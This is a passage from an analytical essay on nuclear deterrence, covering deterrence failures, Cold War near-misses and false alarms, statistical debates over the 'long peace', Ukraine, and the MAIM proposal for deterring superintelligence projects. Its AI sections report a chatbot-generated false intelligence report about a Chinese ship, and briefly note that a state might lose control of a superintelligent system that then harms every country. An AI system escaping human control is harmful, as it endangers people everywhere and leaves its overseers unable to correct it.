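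Fear of what waiting will bring and wishful thinking about war are separate problems, and a stronger threat helps only with the first. Suppose a government values victory at 10 and defeat at −40, and puts the chance of defeat at one half. Attacking is worth $5 - 20 = -15$, so the government holds back if waiting is worth zero. If it values waiting at −20, perhaps because a coup is likely, it attacks. A threat that lowered the value of defeat to −60 would stop it, because attacking would then be worth −25. But if wishful thinking leads the government to put the chance of defeat at only 10%, attacking looks worth $9 - 4 = 5$, and it still looks worth 3 under the stronger threat.

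Stein's main case was Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Israel had taken the Sinai Peninsula in 1967, and Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president from 1970, could not get it back by negotiation. He promised that 1971 would be the year of decision, but the year passed without a war or a settlement. Students protested, and keeping a large army ready for war strained the economy. Egyptian commanders knew that Israel had the better air force, and Sadat put off attacking more than once. By late 1972 he had decided that waiting was worse than attacking.

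Sadat's generals planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip roughly ten kilometres deep, where anti-aircraft missiles could protect their troops from Israeli aircraft, rather than try to reconquer Sinai. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, so it took the build-up along the canal for an exercise. Israel had already mobilised some forces in May 1973 for an attack that never came. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

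The case shows that a credible threat can fail, even from a state that many people already believed had nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that challengers deceive themselves, because Sadat understood Egypt's military weakness and planned around it, and the worst misjudgement was Israel's. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, which Lebow analysed in the same book, fits the argument about wishful thinking better. The ruling generals faced protests at home and convinced themselves that Britain would not fight for the islands.

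Neither attack threatened the defender's survival or made a nuclear reply likely, so leaders might well be more careful when the stakes are higher. The book also concentrated on failures of deterrence, so it left out the leaders who considered attacking and decided not to.

### Sagan's study of American nuclear operations

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, turned from leaders to the organisations under them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he used American nuclear operations to test two theories about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. But researchers at Berkeley who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic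 control found that organisations can be extremely reliable if their leaders put safety first, install backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes.

Sagan chose a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and Strategic Air Command was famous for its discipline. But the declassified records contained many more dangerous incidents than he had expected.

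On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was wired wrongly, so it sounded the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them.

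Sagan found that backups could create dangers of their own. In the 1960s Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium across the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, or if the aircraft had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact with Thule for the start of a Soviet attack.

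Backups also help less than they seem to if one cause can defeat them all. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will all fail once in a million times, since $0.01^3 = 0.000001$. If a single fault, such as a wrong tape in a computer, disables all three once in a thousand times, the risk is about a thousand times higher.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that officers had reasons to hide mistakes or describe them as successes, which made the mistakes harder to learn from. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that his group had described how some organisations stay safe and had never claimed that they could do so forever. His reply narrows the disagreement, but it offers no assurance that nuclear commands will avoid disaster indefinitely.

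### Cuba, October 1962

The missile crisis began with misjudgements on both sides. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev was already sending them, and he seems to have expected Kennedy to accept them once they were in place. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. Strategic Air Command then went to its highest alert short of war.

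Two U-2 flights went wrong on 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba ordered one shot down without permission from Moscow, and the missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The other pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, was collecting air samples near the North Pole to detect Soviet nuclear tests when he lost his bearings in the northern lights and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to bring him home. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and Sagan found that little besides the pilots' discipline would have prevented them from firing. Maultsby glided back to Alaska almost out of fuel. Khrushchev later pointed out to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have mistaken the plane for a bomber.

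On the same day, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The logs of two destroyers confirm this, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The Americans did not know that B-59 and three other Soviet submarines in the area each carried a nuclear torpedo. Inside B-59, the temperature had reached about 120°F (49°C), and some of the crew had fainted.

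Much less is certain about what happened in the control room. The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, and was published in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, lost his temper and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He said Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

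In the newspaper's October 2002 version, Arkhipov argued against firing. In many later retellings, three officers vote and Arkhipov saves the world by being the only one to refuse. Orlov's written account includes neither a vote nor a lone refusal. The idea of a vote may come from a claim, in a press report reproduced by the National Security Archive, that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire. The Archive calls Orlov's description of Savitsky's order "controversial".

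Arkhipov spoke about the submarines at a Moscow conference in 1997, after Savitsky had died, and a translation appears as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He described American aircraft firing their guns close to B-59 after it surfaced, which a captain could have taken for an attack. The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo, but notes that Arkhipov avoided discussing his own role.

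Other recollections suggest that control was loose on both sides. On another of the four submarines, a security officer warned the captain, Nikolay Shumkov, that nobody could arm the nuclear torpedo without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. According to the National Security Archive, Shumkov told his men he did not intend to use it, because the explosion would destroy them too. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, recalled that his crew resented having only practice charges. They packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which fell apart at depth and let the grenades explode beside the submarine's hull.

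The situation was dangerous whether or not the story of the vote is true. American sailors were setting off explosives around a submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear weapon, and its captain could not ask Moscow whether war had begun.

### Computers that reported attacks

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. The following June, a faulty 46-cent chip produced more false reports of missiles, and some bomber crews started their engines.

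The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's report spared his superiors a decision they would have had only minutes to make. But he had no authority to launch anything, and they might also have waited for the radar, so it is an exaggeration to say he alone prevented a war.

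An officer's confidence in an alarm should depend on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack that day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 100, the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. An officer who wrongly thinks that war is close will therefore find a false alarm very convincing.

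### How dangerous was Able Archer?

In November 1983, in an exercise called Able Archer 83, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

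In a 1990 report declassified in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" without realising it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, had reported that Moscow was telling its agents abroad to look for preparations for a surprise attack.

American intelligence agencies judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war. The historian Simon Miles reached a similar conclusion in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives of the former Soviet bloc. He found that the KGB's system for detecting an attack was far from complete and that Soviet officers knew they were watching an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, later said he did not remember Able Archer, although he had thought some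 of NATO's larger autumn exercises dangerous.

The air units do seem to have gone on alert, but there is little evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. Perroots still deserves credit, because he did not know how frightened they were or how they would react to an American alert.

### Good safeguards or good luck?

Defenders of deterrence point out that somebody stopped every one of these incidents. They add that leaders are careful because they know they might lose control, the fear that Schelling's brinkmanship exploits. The Cuban missile crisis supports their argument. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb a missile site if it shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back after Anderson's death. Khrushchev, whose officers had fired without asking him, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he became more eager to talk to Soviet leaders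 when he realised that they truly feared an American attack.

Stated so broadly, the argument cannot be proved wrong, because its defenders can credit fear when leaders are careful and safeguards when leaders are careless but no war follows. Critics can make the same mistake by calling every fault a narrow escape. The world's survival so far does not settle the matter either, because it could be due to luck. Schelling thought that surviving a turn of Russian roulette proves very little for the same reason.

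It is fairer to judge the safeguards by what stopped each incident. In 1979 officers followed procedure and checked the computers' report against the satellites and radars, so that case supports the safeguards. At Volk Field the last barrier was a man in a car. Petrov had some evidence for his decision, but he also described it as partly a gut feeling.

If organisations learn from such incidents, the same kind of failure should also become rarer. The record is mixed. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after the Thule crash, and the superpowers set up a hot line in 1963. But the warning centre in Colorado produced more false warnings of attack only seven months after the 1979 alarm.

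The claim that fear makes leaders careful can also be tested by comparing dangers they knew about with dangers they didn't. Kennedy knew about both U-2s, and he was careful. He also worried about a clash with Soviet submarines, but he did not know they carried nuclear torpedoes, and the destroyers kept dropping charges. Fear probably does make leaders cautious, but it gives much less protection against dangers they don't know about.

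### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

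*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an account from four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which made it look like ordinary, checked work. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was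 a commercial product or a government system.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked inspectors general to investigate, and to also examine reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

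One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. Both judgements seem too strong. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, but still far from a nuclear exchange.

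The way the error spread is more worrying, because readers of an intelligence report usually assume that someone has checked its sources, and the chatbot made it easy to produce the familiar format without the checking. Schuler adds that the military has no single standard for verifying information from AI, although in January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make it an "AI-first" force. By February the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

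### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

Nobody has reported that a government lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia has not made a comparable joint promise with the United States. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

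A more detailed framework issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, barred uses of AI that would remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, and the three senators criticised the revocation in their letter.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes a growing international consensus that machines should not replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. But governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. Kimball wants a binding agreement, regular reports on how each country uses AI in its nuclear operations, and independent audits. Audits will be hard to get because governments keep the details of nuclear command secret even from their allies.

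A promise that covers only the launch decision would also miss errors like the one about the Chinese ship. A human analyst wrote the question, and humans passed on the report and prepared the boarding. The 2022 wording is better in this respect because it also covers the information that leaders receive. To apply it, a government could require somebody to check the original evidence before a warning goes up the chain of command, as officers did in 1979. That check takes time, and a president whose missiles are vulnerable may have very little.

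## Whether nuclear deterrence has kept the peace

The United States has never fought an open war against the Soviet Union or Russia. Nuclear deterrence is an obvious explanation, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe how the years since 1945 would have gone without nuclear weapons. A country that does not attack may have been deterred or may never have wanted to attack, and the two cases look much the same. Governments also choose which crises to enter, so recorded crises are not a representative sample of the occasions on which someone considered a war.

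### Counting successes

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, collected 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third country tried to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the target, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance, the overall strategic balance, the defender's firmness in earlier crises and its possession of nuclear weapons made no clear difference.

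Huth and Russett counted 34 of the 58 cases in a revised set, or 59%, as successes. Using these cases, Huth (1988) found in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* that deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. His statistical model predicted 84% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for guessing "success" every time, but it was tested on the same cases used to fit it.

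The finding on nuclear weapons counts against the view that they keep the peace. But all the cases were attempts to protect a third party, and many took place before 1945, so they provide little evidence about whether the Soviet Union would have attacked a United States without nuclear weapons.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who had studied why challengers attack despite credible threats, reviewed Huth and Russett's cases and rejected most of them. In *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990), they argued that a threat cannot deter a government that never intended to attack, and that Huth and Russett had often failed to establish that intention. According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), they examined 67 cases from the two versions of the data and accepted ten, of which at most two were successes.

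In one of the two cases, the United States kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964 by threatening to suspend aid, not by threatening to fight. In the other, Egypt tried in May 1967 to deter Israel from attacking Syria, but Israel attacked in June.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence of a government's intentions. Huth and Russett included Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 because British intelligence had reported threatening Soviet troop movements, but Lebow and Stein cited historians who thought the pressure was purely diplomatic. Researchers had disagreed just as much over China's shelling of Quemoy in 1958. Russett had once coded it as a deterrence success, two other scholars had coded it as a failure, and Lebow had left it out because he did not think the crisis was acute enough.

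In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) accepted that intentions matter but defended their reliance on what governments visibly said and did, since documents on the attacker's intentions are often unavailable. They argued that without a fixed rule for judging how serious an attacker was, researchers may base that judgement on how the crisis ended. Lebow and Stein had not supplied such a rule. Lebow and Stein's doubts about particular cases were often reasonable, since troops on a border may be there only for show, but their sample of ten cases is too small and too dependent on their own judgement to show that deterrence rarely works.

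### Why crises are a bad sample

Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, objected to judging deterrence only by its failures. Threats might prevent 95 of every 100 attacks that governments would otherwise have made, while the other five turn into crises and then wars. Someone who studied only those five would wrongly conclude that deterrence never works.

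Achen and Snidal considered historians' case studies essential for finding out what a theory should explain, but thought using them to test deterrence theory was "so biased as to be useless". They preferred studies that also include pairs of states that stayed at peace, even though such studies tend to understate the effect of deterrence. For example, if deterrence seems to lower the chance of war by ten percentage points across all pairs, and half the pairs have nothing to fight about, it must lower the chance by twenty points for the other half.

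This is a good defence against Lebow and Stein's conclusion that the theory has failed, but, as Achen and Snidal acknowledged, it does not show that the theory is right.

James Fearon, another political scientist, explained why the two sets of cases gave different results. If a government expects the defender to fight, it will start a crisis only if it badly wants what is at stake, so it will be hard to stop. If it expects the defender to give way, it may start a crisis in the hope of an easy gain and back down as soon as it meets resistance. Threats made during crises should therefore fail most often when they are most believable.

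Suppose two defenders each face 120 potential challengers. Of these, 100 are opportunists who will back down if threatened, and 20 are determined enough to attack anyway.

| | Defender expected to give way | Defender expected to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who start a crisis | 80 | 5 |
| Determined challengers who start a crisis | 20 | 15 |
| Crises in all | 100 | 20 |
| Crises in which the threat works | 80% | 25% |
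| Attacks | 20 | 15 |

The defender with the tough reputation has a much worse record in crises, but it faces only a fifth as many of them and suffers fewer attacks. Lebow and Stein would mostly have excluded the opportunists when they dropped cases with unconvincing threats. Fearon would expect a low success rate among the remaining cases even if deterrence usually works.

Fearon compared two German decisions. In 1903 German warships were pressing Venezuela to pay its debts, and German diplomats did not expect the United States to object. President Theodore Roosevelt massed ships in the Caribbean and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that he would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought there was about an even chance that Russia would fight for Serbia. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed the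 threat, but it did not stop them because they had already accepted that risk.

Alliances may therefore have looked useless in Huth and Russett's data because they mostly deter attackers before a crisis begins. The same could be true of nuclear weapons. In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) used a statistical model in which each side anticipates the other's choice, and found that both nuclear weapons and alliances influenced what attackers and defenders did. Huth and Russett's result on nuclear weapons seems to depend quite heavily on the method.

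### Would the peace have lasted without the bomb?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between the great powers since 1945 the "long peace". Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015) notes that he thought nuclear weapons contributed to it. He also credited the simplicity of a world with two dominant powers, how little they depended on each other economically, and the satellites that let each watch the other's forces.

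Two years later the political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the peace would probably have held without the bomb. He pointed out that the Second World War had killed some 50 million people and that hardly anyone who had lived through it wanted another. The First World War had been terrible too, but it had left powerful countries that wanted more territory. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could start a world war, and both were fairly content with what they had. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism by revolution and subversion, not by invading other great powers. Both sides also believed that a small war between them could grow into a very large one, with or without nuclear weapons.

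Mueller thought Stalin had an excellent reason to fear American industry. During the war the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives, and enough food to give every Soviet soldier more than half a pound a day. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising again and wearing Soviet forces down over several years, as it had done to Japan.

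Jervis replied in the same issue that Mueller had underestimated the difference nuclear weapons make. The Second World War destroyed the governments that started it, but most Germans and Japanese survived, and many later prospered. The victors did better still, and the Soviet Union came out with far more influence than before. A leader planning a conventional war can hope to be on the winning side.

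An attacker in a conventional war can hope to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel did in 1967. Jervis argued that without nuclear weapons, both superpowers would have kept looking for a way to win quickly in Europe. If the Soviet Union had found one and driven the Americans off the continent, the United States might have made peace rather than fight its way back.

Mueller is most persuasive about the first years after the war, when the Soviet Union was exhausted and Stalin had just seen how much American factories could produce. His argument is weaker for later decades, as that memory faded and Soviet conventional forces grew stronger. The two positions are also closer than Mueller's title suggests, since war between the superpowers may have been unlikely for his reasons and even less likely because of the bomb. In his 2018 article *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller still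 maintained that strategists had overestimated the nuclear revolution and the delicacy of the balance of terror.

### Was the peace unusual?

Both explanations assume that the years since 1945 have been unusually peaceful. In an analysis published in 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether they had been more peaceful than expected by chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) describes the test, which uses the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Clauset called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

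| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939, included in the row above | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The last period looks much calmer than the others. To test whether this could be luck, Clauset simulated many histories in which each war kept its real starting date but got a size drawn at random from the actual list of war sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, although nothing in the simulation made the world more peaceful. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

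The 62% figure is somewhat too favorable to the luck explanation, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. People picked 1945 partly because they had a reason to expect a change then. With 24 large wars in 181 years, a rough calculation gives about a 15% chance of five or fewer in one particular period of 64 years, which is still too high to rule out luck.

A more serious limitation is that Clauset studied wars between states in general, not wars between nuclear powers specifically. The wars in Korea and Vietnam count against the long peace in his data, but neither was a direct war between the superpowers. Clauset suggests that more war in Asia, Africa and the Middle East may have offset a real decline among the European powers. His result is strong evidence against a dramatic fall in war worldwide, but much weaker evidence about whether nuclear weapons restrained the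 United States and the Soviet Union.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they become. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he reports that the rate at which states started conflicts, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. If nuclear weapons had made the whole world more peaceful, the fall should have come about forty years earlier.

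Braumoeller also found that small wars are as likely to grow into enormous ones as ever. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. Deterrence theorists could answer that nuclear weapons prevent only the few wars that would be fought between great powers. His data can hardly settle that, because there have been so few wars of that size.

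He thought international orders, such as the alliance of Western democracies, better explained where peace had held. Such orders reduce war among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. This helps explain why France and Germany stopped fighting, but not why NATO and the Soviet bloc never went to war with each other.

People have been impressed by short periods of peace before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, quotes a Victorian writer who thought war was dying out because Britain had enjoyed nearly forty years of peace, "a circumstance unparalleled", even though the Crimean War had already ended that peace. The review adds that large wars are usually so far apart that a few decades without one are not statistically meaningful.

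### What 80 quiet years can show

If the chance of war between the nuclear superpowers is the same every year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is

$$(1-q)^n,$$

where $q$ is the yearly chance. With a yearly chance of 2%, the chance of 80 quiet years is $0.98^{80} \approx 0.20$, or about one in five.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of a war in the next 80 |
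|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 85% | 15% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

By the usual 95% standard, researchers reject a yearly risk of war if it would have given the actual record less than a 5% chance. This rules out yearly risks above about 3.7%, but not a risk of 2%, which would make a war in the next 80 years very likely.

The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that Braumoeller counted about two wars a century that engulfed the whole system of great powers, going back five centuries, which is a rate of close to 2% a year. He calculated that, at that rate, the world would need about 150 years without such a war to establish a trend towards peace.

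The record is even shorter for the theory of the nuclear revolution. If both sides have had secure forces only since the late 1960s, the record covers fewer than 60 quiet years, and the highest yearly risk consistent with it rises to about 5%.

The years without war are still some evidence that deterrence works. Suppose one view is that nuclear weapons cut the yearly chance of war from 1% to 0.2%, and another is that they left it at 1%. The peace had an 85% chance of lasting 80 years on the first view and a 45% chance on the second. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely should now favour the first by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and someone who started out fairly sure of either view would have little reason to change their mind.

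The formula also assigns the same risk to 1962 and 1995, although the two years were not equally dangerous. It leaves out the false alarms and near-collisions of the Cold War, which are evidence that the risk was sometimes well above its average.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives better evidence about motives than most cases in these data sets, because leaders explained in public what they would not do. When President Putin ordered the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. President Biden refused to send American troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and said in March that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III.

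Russia's nuclear weapons appear to have deterred direct NATO intervention in Ukraine. Putin's threats in February 2022 probably mattered less than the arsenal itself, since Biden had already ruled out sending troops in December 2021. NATO also had other reasons to stay out, since Ukraine was not an ally and Russia had a large army. But NATO had bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, neither of which could destroy Western cities, and that difference probably played a part.

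Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Western governments from arming Ukraine. The United States sent long-range rocket launchers in June 2022 and Patriot air defence missiles the next year, and European countries delivered F-16 fighters in 2024. In September 2024 Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles deep into Russia would put NATO countries at war with Russia. Biden gave permission in November. Russia loosened its published conditions for nuclear use and fired a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

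Russia's nuclear arsenal did not protect its territory from Ukrainian attacks. Ukrainian troops crossed the border in August 2024 and held part of the Kursk region for months. Ukrainian drones hit oil refineries and, in June 2025, bomber bases. Jervis had noted a similar case from 1973, when Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights.

This pattern partly fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, since Russia had to deter NATO from sending troops but compel it to stop sending arms. Western governments also added new types of weapons one at a time, so no single delivery seemed worth a nuclear war. In a 2023 article on the war, Stein described American officials as learning by doing, increasing their help in steps and watching how Russia reacted.

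Scholars disagree about how much Russia's nuclear threats achieved. Anna Clara Arndt, Liviu Horovitz and Michal Onderco judged them a failure in their 2023 study, *Russia's Failed Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine*. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued the same year that the threats had been very successful at limiting and delaying Western help. Both views fit the history of most of the weapons, which Western governments first refused and later sent. The delays may have harmed Ukraine considerably, although limited stocks and training time caused some of them.

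Deterrence also seems to have restrained Russia. Russia bombed weapons once they were inside Ukraine but did not openly attack the bases in Poland that many of them passed through. Poland is a NATO member, so such an attack would have risked war with the United States.

It is less clear why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally bound to defend it. American officials took the danger seriously in the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating, and warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences without saying what they would be. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear use that November. A nuclear strike might also have gained Russia little militarily, because Ukrainian troops were widely spread out. Zatsepina sees the absence of nuclear use during the war as evidence for deterrence theory, but suggests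 more cautiously that states may simply be behaving as though its principles still work.

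## Whether threats of sabotage could deter dangerous AI development

Nuclear deterrence discourages a state from using weapons it already has. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang asked whether threats could also discourage a state from building a technology that its rivals fear. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others through AI, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

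### Why rivals would be afraid

Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons much faster than its rivals and perhaps overcome their nuclear deterrents, although disarming a nuclear state would be very hard even with advanced AI. The state might also lose control of the system, which could then harm every country. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control of the system.

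Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call "intelligence recursion". Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both are advancing at the same speed. If American AI systems then start doing research ten times as fast, the lead will grow in another six months to five years of progress at the old rate. China might never close a lead that large, even if it could have lived with the original one.

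The expected response escalates in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and then wider hostilities. As on Kahn's escalation ladder, the lower steps give the other side a chance to back down before the higher ones.

The three authors expect this situation to arise without anyone planning it, but think governments could make it safer. They say rivals should tell one another which projects they would find intolerable, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Rivals should also build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections, which AI might eventually help to carry out. Finally, they should avoid hardening their AI projects against attack. The model for this last idea is the superpowers' 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which deliberately kept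 each side vulnerable to the other.

### Acting before the project succeeds

Six months after the paper appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They stressed that MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for the rival to attack. They compared this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They rejected the objection that MAIM lacks a secure second strike, because they said it was never meant to need one.

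That answers some of the criticism. But if MAIM works differently from MAD, the long peace between the nuclear powers is not evidence that MAIM would work, even if nuclear weapons caused that peace. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, American officials studied ways of attacking its nuclear facilities, but President Johnson decided against an attack.

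MAIM also often involves compellence, which Schelling thought was harder than deterrence. Companies are already building the data centres and training the models, so a rival that objects has to make them stop.

### Can rivals see what is happening?

A government that wants to interrupt a project in time has to know how far the project has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could follow each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than competing American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations admitted that it had surprised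 them.

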